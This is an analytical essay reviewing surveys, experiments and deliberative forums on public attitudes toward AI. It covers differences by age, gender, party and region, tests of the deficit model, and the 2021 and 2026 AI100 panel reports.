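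On other questions, young adults have become the most pessimistic group. Pew found them the most likely to think that AI will be bad for society and for themselves. The share of under-30s who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Gen Z the most pessimistic about jobs, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults. Entry-level work is an obvious possible cause, though none of these results confirms it.

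In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of under-30s were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 30% of people aged 65 and over. Young people were also about twice as likely as old people to worry about human extinction from any cause, so their answer may have had little to do with AI. Pew surveys before and after that poll found that older people were more concerned than younger people about AI in general. Whether the young are more or less afraid of AI depends on both the year and the question. The 2016 panel expected generations to see AI differently, and in most years they have in some form, but the panel did not specify a direction.

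### Gender, education and party

The gender gap has been more persistent. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, reports from Pew's 2026 research that 68% of women and 58% of men think AI is advancing too quickly. Women are also more likely to expect AI to affect them badly over the next twenty years (33%, compared with 27% of men). The gap runs in the same direction as in 2018 and 2020, but the surveys asked different questions, so their results don't establish whether the gap has narrowed.

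Recent evidence on education is more limited. Fox News (2026) lists women without a college degree among the most pessimistic voters, with 60% unfavourable to AI. That figure mixes education with gender, and Democrats were just as negative. GovAI's review concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also worry more about particular risks. YouGov's April 2023 poll is consistent with the point about risks, as 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Younger people probably use AI more, so age may account for some of the difference.

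Political differences have changed the most. In 2018, Democrats were more supportive of AI than Republicans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that as late as the end of 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that by spring 2026, half of employed Democrats were worried about losing work to AI, compared with only 32% of employed Republicans. Conservatives were three points more concerned about extinction than liberals in 2023, but by September 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points.

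One plausible reason is that voters take cues from politicians. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. People who dislike Trump may distrust AI because they associate it with him, but no survey here tests that. That explanation also wouldn't account for the pattern in Britain, where Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits in a range of AI uses.

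None of these differences makes it easy to predict what a particular person thinks. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, measured sixteen worries about AI and found that demographics explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Being a woman and being spiritual had small effects, and political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. This seems to conflict with the gap between liberals and conservatives, but the overall score combined many worries, and conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination in particular.

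A clear gap between groups can explain little of the variation in people's answers. The ten-point gender gap on the speed of AI, for example, accounts for only about 1% of that variation, assuming equal numbers of women and men. The panel's statement that men were "far more positive" is fair as a comparison of averages, but most men and women gave the same answer in 2026.

### Asia and the West

The panel's regional claim has held up better than its claims about age and politics, although it was too simple even in 2020. In Pew's survey of 20 places, 72% of people in Singapore, 69% in South Korea, 67% in India, 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan said AI had been good for society. In France 37% did, and opinion in the United States and Britain was about evenly split. But 60% were positive in both Sweden and Spain. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of 10,005 people in eight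 countries that researchers presented in May 2021, suggests that a single scale from positive to negative is also too simple. It found four themes in people's responses, the ones in its title, and countries differed in how common each theme was.

The research company Ipsos has since asked about AI every year in about thirty countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Ipsos's 2025 survey of 23,216 adults. China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement about products and services that use AI, while North American and European countries generally combined low excitement with high nervousness. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, again found more excitement in Asia and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Latin America was also among the more excited regions, so "Asia and the West" does not describe the divide well.

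Ipsos warns that in many emerging economies, the people it reaches online are more urban, better educated or richer than the population, and it advises readers to treat them as the better-connected part of the country. Educated people tended to like AI more in Pew's survey, so Ipsos's samples could exaggerate enthusiasm in places such as Indonesia. That can't explain the whole pattern, because Pew interviewed representative samples by telephone or face to face and found high approval in Asia too. In an online survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education.

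Enthusiasm and anxiety can also grow together. Across the countries Ipsos surveyed, the share of people who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said those products made them nervous rose from 50% to 52%. Nervousness had risen more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 39% to 52%. That increase overlaps with the jump Pew found in the United States, which suggests the reaction wasn't only American, though the set of countries changed between the Ipsos surveys.

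Some initially sceptical countries have warmed to AI. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, compared with 9 in China. In India, however, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year, while excitement rose by only two. The regional difference is real, but a country's place in it can change within a few years.

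Trust in government may be part of the explanation. In Singapore 81% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, as did 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest figure in the comparison. People who expect competent regulation have less reason to fear the technology. Liking AI could also raise trust in government, if people who like it are less demanding about how a government controls it.

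## Studies of what information and discussion do to attitudes

AI100's advice on informing the public relies partly on the deficit model, the assumption that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it and will view it more favourably once informed. The AI100 panel complained that scientists had not given enough people a "realistic understanding" of AI, and thought the public sometimes blamed AI for harms with other causes. It also pointed to new AI courses in schools and universities. But the panel called many public worries legitimate and said people should understand AI's social risks too. Someone who learns more about bias in AI may well like AI less, so the advice could succeed in informing people and still make them more critical, contrary to the deficit model.

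### Experts, users and novices

The gap between experts and the public seems to support the deficit model. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress* reports a wider gap on work, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting AI to improve how people do their jobs. But experts share the public's expectation that AI will harm elections and personal relationships, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap*.

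Experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. They earn their living from AI, and people who expect it to do harm are less likely to choose that career. Experts are also highly educated, and in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, more educated Americans were more likely to support AI. Even if expertise causes optimism, the effect of years of professional training is a poor guide to the effect of a leaflet or a school course.

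By contrast, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed over roughly the period in which chatbot use grew. Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults had ever used a chatbot in 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. The real growth may be larger, because the 2024 figure would include people who had tried a chatbot once and given up.

In the February survey, however, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% use chatbots, about six in ten users say chatbots help their productivity. Yet 40% of all adults expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years, and only 16% expected it to be good. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but those under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

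Some of this distrust may have little to do with the technology. In the same survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Learning how a neural network works might not remove those doubts.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it, which is close to the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. The researchers favoured the explanation that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it, and that this awe makes it attractive. But being willing to use a product is different from thinking it good for society, as the chatbot figures show.

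None of these comparisons can show how knowledge or experience affects attitudes. People who already like AI may seek out information about it, and people whose employers require them to use it may start with a low opinion of it. Income, age and occupation can affect both knowledge and attitudes. The national average could also have stayed flat because users became more positive about AI while non-users became more worried.

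### Experiments with information

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who receives the information, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from that information. The largest experiment on messages about AI risk tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

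*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

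Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
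| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Seriousness of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

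The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to slightly more than one reader in four moving up by one point. Only one of the last seven rows is negative, whereas all seven should be if the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms. That one result narrowly missed the adjusted threshold, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. But only the second study had British participants, so the third study's American results can't rule out a distraction effect in Britain.

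The experiment's results also fit the 2021 panel's claim about which fears were dominant. In the third study, even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally serious if they happened.

Reading five headlines in a survey also differs greatly from following the news for months. Attention may be scarcer in institutions than in individuals, since a regulator with a fixed budget can't fund work on every risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how extinction narratives affect funding and regulators' priorities.

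Campaigners have drawn a different lesson about extinction messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages describe threats close to home, such as losing work, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They aimed to mobilise the public, so their test could show only what alarms people. Neither they nor Hoes and Gilardi, who used one-sided headlines, gave participants the accurate and balanced information the panel had asked for.

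Trials of AI education are closer to what the panel had in mind. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, being trained. Afterwards, the 141 people who took the tutorial averaged 55.2 on a measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 among 133 people in a control group. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

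Average trust in AI fell slightly more among people who took the tutorial, from 5.13 to 4.70, than in the control group, where it fell from 4.91 to 4.54. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that more knowledge produces more trust, but the two falls were too similar to show that literacy reduces it. The control group had also received material about AI's limitations, which may explain why its trust fell.

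Other researchers don't treat greater trust as the goal of AI education. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned participants to see or not see a short warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their beliefs. It judged the warning by how well participants resisted. By that standard, a course could succeed even if it made people more suspicious of some uses of AI.

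### Opinions before and after deliberation

The panel's most far-reaching advice was to replace one-way education with conversation. Deliberative polls can test this advice. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts with competing views, and then repeat the survey. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, led by James Fishkin, has run most of the polls on AI.

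Many of these were Community Forums organised with Meta. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the 2023 forum on chatbots, which had 1,545 participants in four countries. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the October 2024 forum on AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. In the November 2025 forum, 319 Americans discussed AI wearables such as smart glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the share of participants at each forum who thought AI had positive effects on their lives, combining questions about everyday life, work and personal life.

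| Year | Country | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 | +11.7 |
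| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 | +9.0 |

All ten groups became more positive, by an average of between seven and eight points. This is the best evidence here for the deficit model, but it doesn't show how much of the change would have happened without the discussion. The 2025 forum had a control group that answered both surveys without taking part. In the first survey, its members resembled the participants in age, education and most of their opinions, but the lab did not publish how their answers changed between the surveys.

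Undecided people may also account for part of the rise. Among the 2025 participants, support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%. But the share with no opinion fell by about as much, and opposition hardly changed. The average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The figures on AI's positive effects don't include undecided answers, so the same shift could have happened there.

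Learning may have caused the change, but participants did not learn much about how AI works. In the 2025 forum, the share who could pick out a correct description of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what LLM hallucinations are rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could identify the kind of data language models use, barely more than before, and fewer than half knew how AI models learn. Participants may have warmed to AI because they heard about useful applications, or because they enjoyed the event, which 87% rated as valuable.

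Participants also became more supportive of limits on the glasses. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36% to 24%, while support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%. So participants became both more positive about AI in their own lives and more insistent on controlling it.

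Deliberation did not offset the wider decline in American opinion. The 2025 participants finished at 47.2%, below the 49.8% at which the 2023 group started. The lab writes that the American figure after deliberation fell by 9.7 points between the two forums, but its table gives 7.2. The comparison is rough because the forums discussed different products, though the fall is consistent with the national polls.

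### Who has to listen

The panel hoped that participation would better equip people to take part in democratic decisions about AI. That depends on whether anyone with power has to act on what they say. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company wanted public feedback to complement what it hears from experts, so participants gave advice and Meta made the decisions. Meta also chose the subjects, and in 2025 it asked people how to govern a kind of product it sells. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and Stanford provided the discussion software, but one in five American participants agreed that the software sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

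In November 2025 Stanford extended the model beyond a single company. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes an event that involved 503 people from India and the United States, along with five companies besides Meta, including Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* presents the event as putting everyday people "at the center of decisions about AI agents". Meta's description, "considered feedback", is more accurate, because companies are free not to follow feedback.

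Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI act. The act concerns algorithms that make or inform decisions about matters such as housing and healthcare, rather than chatbots. The study also had control groups of 273 and 67 people.

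Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, went further in 2023 by training an experimental model on principles from the public. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, and Tech Policy Press reports that about 1,000 people helped draft a constitution, a list of written principles for an AI to follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic later chose one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to add to the constitution of its commercial models. Because the participants didn't discuss balanced briefing material or answer the same survey before and after, the project can't show whether taking part changes attitudes to AI.

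The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, which collects views on AI from people in many countries. The organisation says in *Democracy and AI* that Meta, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings, including to decide what to evaluate. If this account is right, the findings had real influence, but the account comes from the organisers, and none of those bodies had to follow the results.

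### The 2026 AI100 report

AI100's third report, published on 10 November 2026, makes a similar criticism. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had twelve members, including Toby Walsh, who had also served in 2021. The ninth of the report's twelve takeaways, as Smith lists them, is that AI is reshaping billions of lives "yet the public has had little say in how it is developed and deployed". The 2021 panel had written that many organisations were already developing ways for the public to participate. The new panel's judgement suggests that these efforts had not given the public much power, which fits the advisory role of the Stanford forums.

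None of the twelve takeaways is about whether people like or fear AI. The tenth returns to the subject of the Terminator claim but is about the risks themselves: dangers once regarded as pure science fiction "are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The new report therefore treats some of those fears as justified and doesn't present them as competing with ethical concerns.

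The two panels agree more closely about who is responsible for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announces a talk by Wooldridge, links to a *Financial Times* article. According to the article, the report presents the deployment of AI as a collective choice rather than inevitable. The 2021 panel had made much the same argument against technological determinism. In the talk, Wooldridge was also to revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far the technology would go. Experts who misjudged their own field are less able to tell the public which of its expectations are mistaken.

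*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a poll in which many American voters wanted more influence over AI and half said it was moving too fast. According to Constantin, voters later rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the week before the AI100 report came out. They may have opposed the data centres because of electricity or water use, without having any view on AI itself.
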